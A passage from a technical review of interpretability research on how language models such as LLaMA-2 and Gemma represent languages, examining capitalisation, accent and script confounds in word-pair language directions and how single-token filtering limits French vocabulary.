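| Pairs that drop a capital (k) | Share of a full difference (k/46) | Overlap with the capital axis | Turn away from language |
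|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1° |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 6° |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 12° |
| 19 (every month and day) | 0.41 | 0.38 | 22° |

The real k is unknown, as are the number of accented French words on the list and the number of near-identical spellings such as "September" and "septembre". The printed example, "April", is weak evidence about k, because Park and colleagues probably took the first pair from each list in alphabetical order. They print one example for each of 27 concepts, and 26 of these examples begin with a, b or c.

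With k = 1, the overlap would be about 0.02, hardly distinguishable from the 0.016 typical of two random directions in LLaMA-2, so an overlap that stands out on a heatmap suggests at least a handful of pairs like "April". This is only a rough guide because the language and capital parts may differ in length. The causal inner product also gives less weight to properties that vary a lot over the vocabulary, as capitalisation may well do. If it halved the capital part relative to the language part, ten pairs would produce an overlap of only 0.11.

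In German the effect should be much larger. If 25 of the 35 French–German pairs were nouns, the share would be 0.71 and the direction would turn by 36°.

### Accents

Accents don't cancel either, because English words almost never have them. The confound with capital letters was noticed only because capitalisation happened to be one of the 27 concepts. None of the 27 concerns accents, so nobody could have noticed a similar overlap with them.

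An accent direction needs pairs that keep the language and the word fixed, such as "deja" and "déjà". Writers do leave accents out, so a model may well see both forms. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of language models trained mainly on Romanian, identifies two opposite effects of inconsistent accents. Some different words merge, so that "fată" (a girl) and "fata" (the girl) both appear as "fata", while other words split, so that "mamă" also appears as "mama". French words can merge too, as when "où" (where) loses its accent and becomes "ou" (or). This pair would be a poor choice for an accent direction, since the vector for "ou" mostly has to represent "or".

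Some evidence suggests that accents matter inside models, though none of it is for French word pairs. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted sentences from languages such as Hindi and Russian into Latin letters, once with accents and other marks and once without. They then looked in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B for language-associated units, which are neurons or sparse autoencoder features that are active mainly on one language. The two Latin versions had few of these units in common, only slightly more than they shared with the original script.

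The result probably exaggerates what would happen in French. Few people write Hindi in Latin letters with a full set of marks, so the models probably saw little such text, whereas French is normally written with accents. The method may also add to the difference, because Verma and colleagues selected units separately for each version of the whole collection. Whether a unit counts as selective for Hindi depends on how it responds to the other languages, and their spelling changed at the same time. Spanish, the closest case to French, had clearly more overlap between its original and converted text than the other languages did. This is expected, because there is little to convert in Spanish apart from the accents.

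Tests of model behaviour suggest that accents matter less than this. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares the effects of different tokenizers, includes Italian questions with the wrong accent, such as é for è. Accuracy fell by an average of 10% of its original value (for example, from 70% to 63%). Adding marks to Farsi, which usually omits them, lowered accuracy by 41% on the same measure. The smaller Italian drop implies that models can often connect a wrongly accented word with the right one. But we can't use the Italian result to estimate how much accents might contribute to the English–French direction, because a model's layers could connect the two spellings even if their vectors were far apart, and because a wrong accent is a smaller change than a missing one.

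The model that Park and colleagues used may be worse at making this connection. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts* (2025) reports that the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B did poorly when given a simple instruction to restore the missing marks, and that the researchers had to write a clearer prompt. Poor Romanian or trouble with the instruction could explain the poor result as easily as a weak association between the two spellings.

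### Whether a small overlap matters

Marinov and colleagues argue that spelling conventions can shape the geometry "without undermining conceptual separability". This is true if it means that language and capitalisation are different things. But even if the two concepts are separable, the word pairs that researchers use to measure language can also differ in capitalisation, so a direction computed from those pairs may not represent language alone.

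The reply is more convincing as a claim that the effect is small. Under the assumptions above, ten capital-dropping pairs would still leave the direction with a cosine of 0.98 with the pure language axis. That is a 12° error, which would make almost no difference when telling French passages from English ones. But capitals are only one of several properties that could contribute. Five such properties, each with a share of 0.22 and perpendicular to the language axis and to each other, would turn the direction by 26°.

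The baseline for comparison also matters. An overlap of 0.2 would be about 13 times the typical value for random directions in LLaMA-2, so it could be small for practical purposes and still be more than chance.

A small overlap can also have visible effects on particular words. To steer a model with a concept direction γ̄, Park and colleagues add α times Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ to the context vector, where α sets the strength. From the softmax rule, the log-odds of "King" against "king" then change by

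α × ⟨γ̄, γ(King) − γ(king)⟩

with the causal inner product in the brackets. This is α times the projection of one capitalisation pair onto the concept direction, so any overlap with capitalisation becomes a side effect of steering. Park and colleagues tried this after phrases such as "Long live the". Adding the lower-to-upper direction made "King" more likely relative to "king", and adding the French–Spanish direction didn't. French–Spanish is the one language contrast in their study that doesn't overlap with capitalisation, so it was the least likely to show the problem. If English–French overlaps with the predicted sign, steering towards French should favour "king" over "King", even though both words are English.

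### A test with matched pairs

One could settle this by recomputing the direction from pairs that match in capitals and accents, and measuring the angle between it and the original. This would be a small job, because Park and colleagues have released their code and LLaMA-2 is available to researchers. Neither they nor Marinov and colleagues report having done it.

The simplest version leaves out every pair that changes a capital or an accent. The problem is that leaving out any pairs will turn the average a little. Suppose ten of the 46 pairs have to go, and the part of each difference that is peculiar to its own pair is three times as long as the language part. Removing ten pairs at random would then typically move the average by

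3 × √(1/36 − 1/46) = 0.23

This is about as much as the 0.22 that ten capitals contribute. The turn is therefore informative only if it is clearly larger than the turn from removing ten random pairs, measured over many random draws.

A more sensitive measurement is how far the average moves along the lower-to-upper direction. Random movement is spread over 4,096 dimensions, so typically only about 0.23/64, or 0.004, would fall along any one of them. If the capitals on the list cause the overlap, removing the pairs that drop a capital should nearly eliminate it. If the overlap remains, something else about English and French words is responsible, such as how often each kind of word begins a sentence.

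Repairing the pairs would be even better than discarding them. Replacing "avril" with "Avril" changes only the capital, so each such repair moves the average by exactly 1/46 of γ(Avril) − γ(avril), with no random movement to subtract. This works only where the capitalised French form is also a single token. Even then the repair is imperfect, because "Avril" occurs mostly at the start of sentences or as a first name, while "April" can occur anywhere.

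Accents are harder to correct for, because removing the accent from "février" gives a misspelling, "fevrier", which would be much rarer and may have no token of its own. The practical option is to split the list into pairs with and without an accented French word, compute a direction from each group, and compare the angle between the two directions with the angle obtained from random groups of the same sizes. An angle no larger than the random one would mean that accents add little. A larger angle would need further checking, because accented and unaccented words may also differ in frequency.

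## Does a model treat a language as the same when only its script changes?

A model only partly treats a language as the same when its script changes. When researchers rewrite a text in another script, larger models represent its meaning in much the same way, and there is a hint that they also represent which language it is in. But the units most specific to one language mostly change with the script.

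A language with two scripts lets researchers change the writing while keeping the language the same, which English–French pairs can't do because they change both together. The Serbian word for "house" is "kuća" in Latin letters and "кућа" in Cyrillic. Its grammar and meaning are the same in both, but the two spellings have no characters in common. The final letters look alike, but a computer stores them as different characters.

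If a model has a component for Serbian that is separate from spelling, that component should be active on both the Cyrillic and Latin versions of a sentence. The model's activity on the two versions should overlap little if it stores only typical spellings. But the two versions also have the same meaning, so a model could represent them alike without representing Serbian at all. Isolating the language therefore also requires comparing sentences with different meanings.

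### Units that are active mainly on one language

Verma and colleagues identified language-associated units with a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced the score for neurons, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) extended it to sparse autoencoder features.

Let P(j, k) be the share of tokens in language k on which unit j is active. Dividing each unit's shares by their total gives numbers P′ that add up to one, and the score is their entropy:

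LAPE(j) = −Σ P′(j, k) log P′(j, k), summed over the languages k

The entropy is low when most of a unit's activity falls on a few languages. With four languages and invented numbers:

| Unit (invented numbers) | Hindi | Russian | English | Spanish | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Hindi | 30% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.40 |
| English and Spanish | 0% | 0% | 30% | 30% | 0.69 |
| All four languages | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1.39 |

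Verma and colleagues discarded neurons that were never very active in any language, then kept the 1% with the lowest scores. A neuron can be active in several languages and still qualify. Sparse autoencoder features had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in at least one language, which favours features that are active regardless of a sentence's topic.

For the script experiment, they selected units from 997 sentences in 11 languages, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Spanish, and then from the same sentences romanized (written in Latin letters). They measured the overlap between the two sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

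In Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, the overlap between romanized text and the native script was typically below 0.3. This is low but not negligible, since two sets of equal size with an overlap score of 0.3 share 46% of their members. Verma and colleagues report an overall score of about 0.11 for Llama-3.2-1B, which means about 20% are shared. Neuron overlap was highest in the middle layers, at about 0.3, while the overlap between sparse autoencoder features stayed low throughout the model.

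The overlap between romanized text and English was near zero, so the models don't simply process romanized Hindi as if it were English. As with accents, though, the selection method may exaggerate the difference. In the original collection, only English and Spanish use Latin letters, so a unit that is active on any text in those letters would get a low LAPE score and count as associated with both languages. In the romanized collection, every language uses Latin letters, so the same unit would get a high score and be excluded. This is an inference from the method, and the number of such units is unclear.

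Some units were selected in both scripts. Verma and colleagues tested how well each unit's average activity predicted properties of the languages, such as their family and syntax, and these units predicted them best. With so few languages, some units will predict well by chance, but chance alone should not make one group of units better than the others. A minority of units may therefore represent something about a language beyond its letters.

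### Shuffled words and replaced activity

Verma and colleagues also kept the words of each sentence but shuffled their order. The units changed much less than they did when the script changed. In Llama-3-8B, the overlap was about 0.60 between original and shuffled text, compared with about 0.25 between scripts. In the smaller Llama model, the overlap between original and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and the languages written in Cyrillic. They conclude that the units mostly reflect surface form and not syntax.

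The experiment suggests that the units don't depend much on syntax. It is weaker evidence that they respond to spelling instead of language, because a shuffled French sentence is still recognisably French. The high scores for Chinese, Japanese and Thai may have a trivial cause. These languages don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits sentences at spaces would leave them almost unchanged. This wouldn't explain the stability of Korean and Russian, which use spaces.

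Verma and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect what a model writes by replacing their activity while the model ran. On Hindi text, they set the selected neurons to their average values for English, and on English text to their average values for Hindi. They did this separately for the neurons selected only in the original script and those selected in both scripts. They then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The table gives the perplexity after the replacement divided by the perplexity before it.

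| Text | Neurons replaced | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Original script only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Hindi | Both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| English | Original script only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| English | Both scripts | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Replacing the neurons tied to one script usually had the larger effect, but its direction varied. In Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity on Hindi fell to less than a third of its original value. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the model often switching from Hindi to English, which it predicts more easily. For the eightfold rise in the larger model, they mention switches to other languages, such as Bengali. Each explanation is plausible, but together they could account for almost any result. The first also works only if perplexity was measured on the model's own output, because a model that switched to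 English should do worse on fixed Hindi sentences.

It seems unwise to rely on the exact perplexity ratios, because the perplexities themselves are strange. For English text in Llama-3.2-1B, the replacement added about 1,177 to the perplexity and multiplied it by 1.50, so the original perplexity must have been about 2,400. A model that writes fluent English would normally score in the tens or lower on ordinary sentences. In a related experiment on Gemma-2-2B, switching off random neurons changed the perplexity by factors between 0.15 and 3.15.

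The text that the models generated is more convincing evidence. When Verma and colleagues switched off the neurons that survived shuffling, the models began to mix scripts within single words. Gemma-2-2B, for example, started the Hindi word for "malaria" in Devanagari and finished it with the Latin letters "ria". These neurons apparently help a model stay in one script from token to token. In the main text of their paper, Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons least affected by surface changes matter most for generating text. But for the change of script, the Llama figures and the summary in the paper's appendix suggest the opposite.

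### Serbian in two alphabets

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) studies Serbian and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The test set has 30 English triplets, each with an original sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne had them translated into Serbian Cyrillic and converted the translations into Latin letters by a fixed rule. Karne then ran each sentence through Gemma 3 models of five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For three or four layers per model, Karne recorded which of 65,536 sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token and compared these sets by Jaccard similarity.

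Averaged over all models and layers, the overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts, about 0.54 for paraphrases in one script, 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different Serbian scripts, and 0.19 for unrelated sentences in Serbian and English. Karne concludes that the features represent meaning more than spelling, because rewording a sentence changed them slightly more than rewriting it in the other alphabet.

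The averages hide a change with model size:

| Sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrases, one script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated, one script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, two scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

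The comparison with paraphrases supports Karne's conclusion only for models with 4 billion parameters or more. In the smallest model, changing the script had a clearly larger effect than rewording the sentence.

The first two rows mostly measure meaning, so they are the wrong rows for the question of language. Karne's 14 comparisons don't include one between the same sentence in English and Serbian. If the overlap between those two versions were also around 0.6, the first row would only show that the model represents meaning independently of both language and script.

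The last three rows are more useful because they compare unrelated sentences. In the largest model, unrelated Serbian sentences had an overlap of 0.21 whether or not their scripts matched, while unrelated Serbian and English sentences had an overlap of 0.16. So changing the script made no visible difference, and changing the language made a small one. This is the best evidence in either paper that the model represents a language independently of its script.

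This is still weak evidence. The difference is only 0.05, measured on 30 triplets, and it doesn't show that the common features are specific to Serbian. They could equally be active on any Slavic language or any language that is rare in the training data. Adding Czech, which uses Latin letters, and Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic, would help distinguish these possibilities. Karne also acknowledges that overlap alone doesn't show whether the model uses the common features.

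### Why the two results differ

Neither paper tests why its results differ from the other's, so the explanations here are inferences.

Much of the difference probably comes from which units the researchers counted. Suppose 80 features are active on each version of a Serbian sentence and 60 of them are shared. Karne's method gives an overlap of 60/(80 + 80 − 60) = 0.60. If those 60 features represent the sentence's meaning, and are also active on its translations into other languages, LAPE would exclude them all as unselective. That would leave only the 20 features specific to each script, so the overlap for the same model would be zero.

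*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that models represent meaning in the same way across scripts. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of a word. They copied the model's internal vectors for that word and inserted them into a second run, where the model was translating a different word into Italian. If the copied vectors contain the first word's meaning, the model should output the Italian for that word. The probability that it did so was nearly the same whether the first word was in Devanagari or in romanized Hindi. This result could hold even if Verma and colleagues' language-associated units differed completely between the two scripts.

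The choice of units can't explain everything, however. Features tied to one script should make unrelated sentences in that script more alike than unrelated sentences in different scripts. Suppose each sentence had 100 active features and the overlap across scripts was 0.21. If two sentences in the same script shared five more features, their overlap would be 0.25. Karne found a gap of about this size in the smallest model but none in the largest. The 27-billion-parameter model therefore doesn't seem to have many features tied to one Serbian script, at least at the last token of a sentence.

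Familiarity with the text may be part of the reason. Serbian speakers use both alphabets every day, and one converts exactly into the other. The romanized Hindi in the other study is less natural. People who write Hindi in Latin letters usually spell the word for "mango" as "aam", while letter-by-letter conversion typically gives "āma".

Verma and colleagues checked whether the models understood the romanized text by having them translate it into English. They scored the translations by their similarity to a reference translation, with higher scores for closer matches:

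| Text translated into English | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, native script | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Hindi, romanized | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Russian, native script | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Russian, romanized | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The smallest model could hardly read romanized Hindi, which helps explain why it represented the text differently from Hindi in Devanagari. Russian is the better test because the larger models translated it almost equally well in both scripts. Verma and colleagues report that the overlap between units was still low, which suggests that poor understanding isn't the only cause of the difference.

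Overlap between scripts increased with model size in both studies, so their results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Verma and colleagues describe the separation between scripts as a lasting trait of the models, but their overlap figure rose from about 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 0.25 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Karne's overlap for identical sentences also rose with size. Karne's largest model has three times as many parameters as Verma's largest, so scale may explain some of the disagreement. Applying LAPE to Serbian, and Karne's comparisons to romanized Hindi, would show how much each of these differences contributes.

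### A vector that changes the script

Even if a model represents a text's meaning the same way in both scripts, it still has to choose which script to write in. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) looked for this choice in four models, using Hindi and Arabic in native and Latin letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained to tell the scripts apart was little better than chance in the early layers and almost perfect in the late ones. The early result is odd, because the two scripts use different tokens and should be easy to tell apart from the start. On two other measures, the representations of the two scripts also moved apart in later layers.

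At each layer, they then subtracted the average internal vector for sentences in one script from the average for the same sentences in the other. Adding these differences while the model ran usually changed the script of its answer. When asked in Devanagari how to improve time management, the steered model gave advice in romanized Hindi. This suggests that the model can change script without changing language, but the researchers counted any answer detected as being in the intended script as a success, so an English answer would also have counted as a switch from Devanagari to Latin letters.

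Steering from Latin letters to the native script worked almost every time, even at low strength, while the reverse was less reliable. This pattern reversed when the researchers averaged the Hindi and Arabic vectors and applied the result to other languages. The averaged vector towards Latin letters worked on most of the scripts they tried, including Cyrillic, Greek and Thai. The opposite vector led to different scripts in different languages, sometimes pushing Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic.

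Gurgurov and colleagues infer that the vector represents a coarse contrast between Latin and non-Latin writing. The French case also suggests that script and language are not fully independent in a model. The researchers identified these scripts from the characters alone, so the output could have been French in Arabic letters or simply Arabic. Arabic seems likelier, because French is very rarely written in Arabic letters. Script and language may be causally separable in principle, but a model learns to combine them freely only where its training text does.

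The same asymmetry appeared inside the model. Gurgurov and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in a text. They ran the model on the same Hindi prompt in both scripts and copied the output of individual heads from the Devanagari run into the Latin one. Copying five heads in the later layers at every step switched every answer to Devanagari. Copying them only for the first token switched 36%, and copying five random heads had no effect. No comparably small group stood out for Latin script. When the researchers switched off the ten most important heads, a fifth of the answers to Devanagari prompts came out in Latin script, as if it were the default.

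Saji and colleagues had found a related pattern in models trained mainly on English. They applied each model's final scoring step to its middle and late layers to see which token it would output if it stopped there. When LLaMA-2 translated "door" into Hindi, Latin-letter pieces of "darwaza" appeared before the Devanagari ones. This happened in six of the seven languages they measured, all except Chinese. For most languages, though, the Latin-letter pieces appeared in at most 20% of cases even at the last token of a word, where they were most common. The survey *Scripts Through Time* (2026) describes the finding as nascent.

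### Languages that differ only in their symbols

An older group of experiments used pairs of languages that differ only in their symbols. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) made a copy of English, called Fake-English, by replacing each character with another one far away in the computer's character table. Fake-English has the same grammar, meanings and word frequencies as English but shares no written words with it.

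They trained versions of BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words, on pairs of languages. Then they taught each model a reasoning task in one language and tested it in the other. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Taught in → tested in | Accuracy |
|---|---|
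| English → Spanish | 72.3% |
| Fake-English → Spanish | 70.9% |
| English → Hindi | 60.1% |
| Fake-English → Hindi | 59.6% |
| Fake-English → Fake-English | 78.0% |
| Fake-English → English | 77.5% |

Replacing every symbol made almost no difference, but the structure of the text mattered more. When K and colleagues scrambled the word order during training, accuracy in Hindi fell from 59.6% to as low as 43.1%. When they replaced the Hindi training text with random words in their usual frequencies, it fell to 36.3%, close to chance. Word frequency can affect the English–French direction, but it isn't enough on its own for a model to connect two languages.

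Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, simplified the method by giving every token a second number, so that "house" and its copy were unrelated tokens to the model. They trained a very small BERT on the New Testament in both versions and scored, from 0 to 1, how well its vectors matched words and sentences with their translations. The model scored 0.70, and most tokens were close neighbours of their copies. The score fell to 0.25 when each version contained a different half of the text, and to 0.01 when the copy's sentences ran backwards. As *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) points out, the training text had only 228,000 words, and the researchers measured how similar the vectors were but didn't test whether the model could transfer a skill.

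Models that predict the next word don't always treat two copies of a language as the same. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained small models of this kind on English and a cloned English, with each passage appearing in only one of the two. With equal amounts of both, the vectors of matching tokens had an average cosine of 0.02. The model also predicted English slightly worse than one trained on the English half alone, so it had in effect learned the same language twice. When 90% of the text was in one version, the cosine rose to 0.28.

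A word-pair direction should exist even between English and a cloned copy of it, which has the same grammar, vocabulary and meanings and, with equal amounts of text, the same word frequencies. Each passage is in one version throughout, so after cloned text the model should strongly prefer the cloned token for "house" to the original one, and after English text the reverse. By the softmax rule, this preference depends on the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. The same holds for "dog", "April" and every other word, so all the differences must have a part in common. The pairs should therefore pass a leave-one-out test, and their average should separate English passages from cloned ones. The direction would represent only which set of symbols is in use. This is a deduction, since the cloning studies measured alignment and transfer, not this direction.

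### What carries over to English and French

English and French both use the Latin alphabet, so subtracting an English word's vector from a French word's should largely cancel any contrast between Latin and other scripts. This makes the English–French direction less affected by script than an English–Russian one. The remaining differences in writing are conventions such as accents and capitals.

Languages that share a script also share tokens. Schäfer and colleagues trained models on real English and French, with 90% of the text in English. Giving both languages the same token wherever their spellings matched lowered the perplexity on French from 31.9 to 29.0. Shared tokens may help a model connect the two languages, an advantage that is smaller for a language whose script differs from that of English.

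But the argument about cloned languages also applies to English and French, because "house" and "maison" are different tokens even though their letters are not new to the model. A model could learn which tokens tend to occur together without representing French separately, and the word pairs would still agree.

The script experiments also measured something different from the word-pair direction. Karne, for example, found the overlap in features inside the model, whereas the word-pair direction comes from unembedding vectors, which the model uses only at the last step. Even a model that represents Serbian the same way in both scripts needs different unembedding vectors for "kuća" and "кућа", or it couldn't choose between them.

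One could repeat the word-pair experiment with Serbian to see whether any language component remains at this last step. Suppose an average word vector is the sum of a language part and a script part, and that all the different parts are perpendicular and have length one. The directions from English to Latin-script Serbian and from English to Cyrillic Serbian then have a cosine of 0.71 if the two Serbian lists share the same language part, and 0.35 if their language parts are unrelated. Real vectors won't fit these assumptions exactly, but a value near 0.71 would show that word pairs can detect a language independently of its letters. It would be difficult to find enough Serbian words that are single tokens in both alphabets.

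## How does splitting words into tokens limit which French words can be used?

Requiring each word to be a single token excludes most French words from the word-pair experiments, because a vocabulary built mainly from English text has whole-word tokens for only the most common French words. The French words that remain tend to be short, frequent or spelled like English words. They can still be misleading, because a French word may share its token with an English one, as "pain" (bread) does.

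### How an algorithm builds a vocabulary

LLaMA-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which *EuroLLM* (2024) also adopts for a family of European models. The algorithm starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text. If "t" and "h" are the most frequent pair, they become the token "th", and a later merge may join "th" and "e" into "the". The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches its planned size, 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2.

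A word becomes a single token only if its last merge happens before the vocabulary is full. This depends on how often the word occurs in the whole sample, not on how common it is in its own language. Suppose a sample contains a billion English words and ten million French ones, and a word needs about 1,000 occurrences to get its own token. An English word then has to make up one in a million English words, while a French word has to make up one in ten thousand French words.

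These numbers are invented, and the real algorithm also counts strings inside longer words, but the example shows why most French words with their own tokens are very common. French verbs also have more forms than English verbs, 48 against five according to *CroissantLLM* (Faysse, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), so each form is rarer.

### Token counts for the same text

Researchers measure the effect by tokenizing texts with the same content in both languages. *The African Language Tax* (2026) gives tokens per word on FLORES-200+, a set of sentences translated into many languages. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted the tokens in 1,997 English news sentences and their professional French translations. The last column of the table gives Serval's French total divided by the English total.

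| Tokenizer | English tokens per word | French tokens per word | French total / English total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Tekken | 1.26 | 1.44 | 1.31 |
| OpenAI o200k | 1.22 | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3 | 1.25 | 1.71 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 1.58 |
| Llama 4 | 1.23 | 1.45 | not measured |

*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports similar averages over six tokenizers, 1.23 tokens per word for English and 1.52 for French.

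Word splitting accounts for only part of the difference. Ovcharov counts words by the spaces between them, so "l'été" is one word even though it contains an article and a noun. Serval's French translations also had 18% more characters than the English originals. Per character, French still needed 11% to 33% more tokens than English.

The ratio also doesn't show how finely a tokenizer splits both languages. The tokenizer of recent Claude models has a mid-range ratio of 1.45, but it splits the English sentences into about 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the other tokenizers. With this tokenizer, fewer English words would probably pass a single-token filter, too.

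The share of French in the text used to build a tokenizer's vocabulary seems to affect how often French words are split more than the vocabulary's size does. Tekken and Llama 3 both have roughly 130,000 tokens, yet they are at opposite ends of Serval's range. Serval also built tokenizers with 50,000 tokens from proceedings of the European Parliament, varying only the share of French. French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English when the share was zero, and 1.17 times as many when it was 25%. Larger shares helped French little and made English tokenization worse.

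However, better data wouldn't remove every difference between languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that training tokenizers on parallel text did not meaningfully reduce these differences. It attributes them largely to how a tokenizer's design interacts with features of each language.

Neither set of counts includes LLaMA-2, but we can estimate its French–English ratio because it has the same tokenizer as the first LLaMA. Faysse and colleagues built a tokenizer of nearly the same size as LLaMA's from English, French and code. The LLaMA tokenizer was about 17% less efficient than theirs on French web pages and up to 40% less efficient on encyclopedia articles. Serval tested the bilingual tokenizer on 1,000 parallel sentences and found a French–English ratio of 1.12. Raising that by 17% to 40% gives about 1.3 to 1.6 for LLaMA-2. This range is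 rough because the texts differ and the LLaMA tokenizer is also slightly less efficient on English.

### What the filter removes

The filter is needed because the log-odds formula for "house" and "maison" works only for single tokens. To write "princess", LLaMA-2 has to output "prin" and then "cess". Compared with the single token "queen", the log-odds are

log [P(princess given x) / P(queen given x)] = λ(x)·(γ(prin) − γ(queen)) + log P(cess given x and prin)

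The last term depends on a new context vector, which the model computes after producing "prin", so no fixed difference between two stored vectors gives the odds for the whole word. One could ignore this term when the ending is almost certain, but the vector for "prin" would then have to represent every word that begins with that token.

Counts for running text understate how much vocabulary the filter removes, because short words like "de" and "la" make up so much of any French text. A list of different words is more informative. The paper by Park and colleagues prints only one of its 46 English–French pairs, so the best published check is a sample of other words. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) gives token counts for words such as "dog", "money" and "thermodynamics" and for their French translations:

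| Model | English words with one token | French words with one token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 66 of 75 (88%) | 39 of 64 (61%) |
| Aya 23 35B | 59 of 75 (79%) | 32 of 64 (50%) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 65 of 75 (87%) | 21 of 64 (33%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 of 75 (73%) | 20 of 64 (31%) |

Mixtral is the best guide to LLaMA-2 because their vocabularies are about the same size, and only a third of the French words are single tokens in Mixtral. The percentages don't apply to French as a whole, since the researchers chose words with different numbers of tokens. The English figure for Llama 3.1 is surprisingly low, possibly because of whether the researchers entered the words with a space before them. Many tokenizers have different tokens for a word with and without that space.

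Larger dictionaries lose far more of their entries when only single-token words can be used. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) used the Open Multilingual WordNet, a set of linked dictionaries in many languages. For most models, fewer than 1% of its entries were single tokens. Dictionaries contain many rare and technical terms, so the share should be considerably higher for everyday French.

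The smaller sample also suggests that the French words that pass the filter are often ones spelled the same in English. About 16 of its words, such as "table" and "police", have the same spelling in both languages, and the researchers included some of them for that reason. The same string always produces the same tokens, so these words pass in French whenever they pass in English. If they are single tokens as often as the English words in general, which is 73% of the time in Llama 3.1, they account for about 12 of the 20 French words that pass. Only eight of the other 48 French words, or one in six, would then be single tokens.

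The French words that Park and colleagues print for their language contrasts fit the expected pattern. "Avril", "maison", "ami", "année", "déjà" and "musique" are all common, and none has more than seven letters. Six words are too few to prove much, but the other French words on the list are probably similar.

The bias towards common words helps in one way, by narrowing the frequency gap between French words and their translations. But it also means we don't know whether the English–French direction applies to most French words. The Wikipedia test doesn't settle this, because its test words also had to be single tokens, so a direction that worked only for short, common words could pass.

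The filter also complicates comparisons between models. Marinov and colleagues applied it to the vocabulary of each model they studied, so the directions for Qwen3, Mistral and Llama 3 probably come from different lists of word pairs. Using only the pairs that are single tokens in all three models would rule this out as a cause of differences between them.

CroissantLLM, which Faysse and colleagues trained with their bilingual tokenizer, could provide a more direct test of the filter's effect, because more French words should be single tokens in its vocabulary. Researchers could compute one direction from French words that are also single tokens in LLaMA-2 and another from French words that aren't. If the two directions agree about as well as directions from random groups of the same sizes, the filter makes little difference.

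### Tokens with more than one use

The filter doesn't help when a French word shares its token with something else, as "est" does with the start of "estuary". Park and colleagues' other example is "bas" (down), which also begins "basalt", "basil" and "baseline". They say this problem "cannot be handled" and adds a lot of noise to their results.

"Est" is also a bad choice because it usually means "is" in French, though Park and colleagues translate it as "east". Pairing it with "east" compares an ordinary English noun with one of the most common French verb forms.

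Some French words are also complete English words with unrelated meanings:

| Spelling | Meaning in French | Dictionary pair |
|---|---|---|
| pain | bread | bread → pain |
| chat | cat | cat → chat |
| four | oven | oven → four |

In mostly English text, "pain" nearly always means suffering, so γ(pain) − γ(bread) would mainly be the difference between two English words.

To estimate roughly how much this could weaken the direction, suppose the language part of a token's vector equals the share of its uses that are French, so it is 0 for a purely English word and 1 for a purely French one. If there is 100 times as much English text as French and "pain" is equally common in both languages, about 1% of its uses are French. The pair contributes about 0.01 to the language part instead of 1. Five such pairs among 46 would lower the average from 1 to 0.89.

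That loss is modest, and the unrelated meanings should largely cancel because suffering, conversation and the number four have little in common. Some of these pairs would reverse the frequency difference, since "four", for example, is much more common than "oven" in English text. Real vectors may not follow this simple proportion, because training adjusts a single vector to work in both kinds of context.

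When a French word has the same spelling and meaning as its English translation, as "table" does, the pair's difference is γ(table) − γ(table) = 0, however well the model knows French. If ten of 46 pairs were like this, the average difference would shrink to 36/46 of the average for the other pairs. Dividing the average by its length removes that factor, so the final direction would be the same as without those ten pairs.

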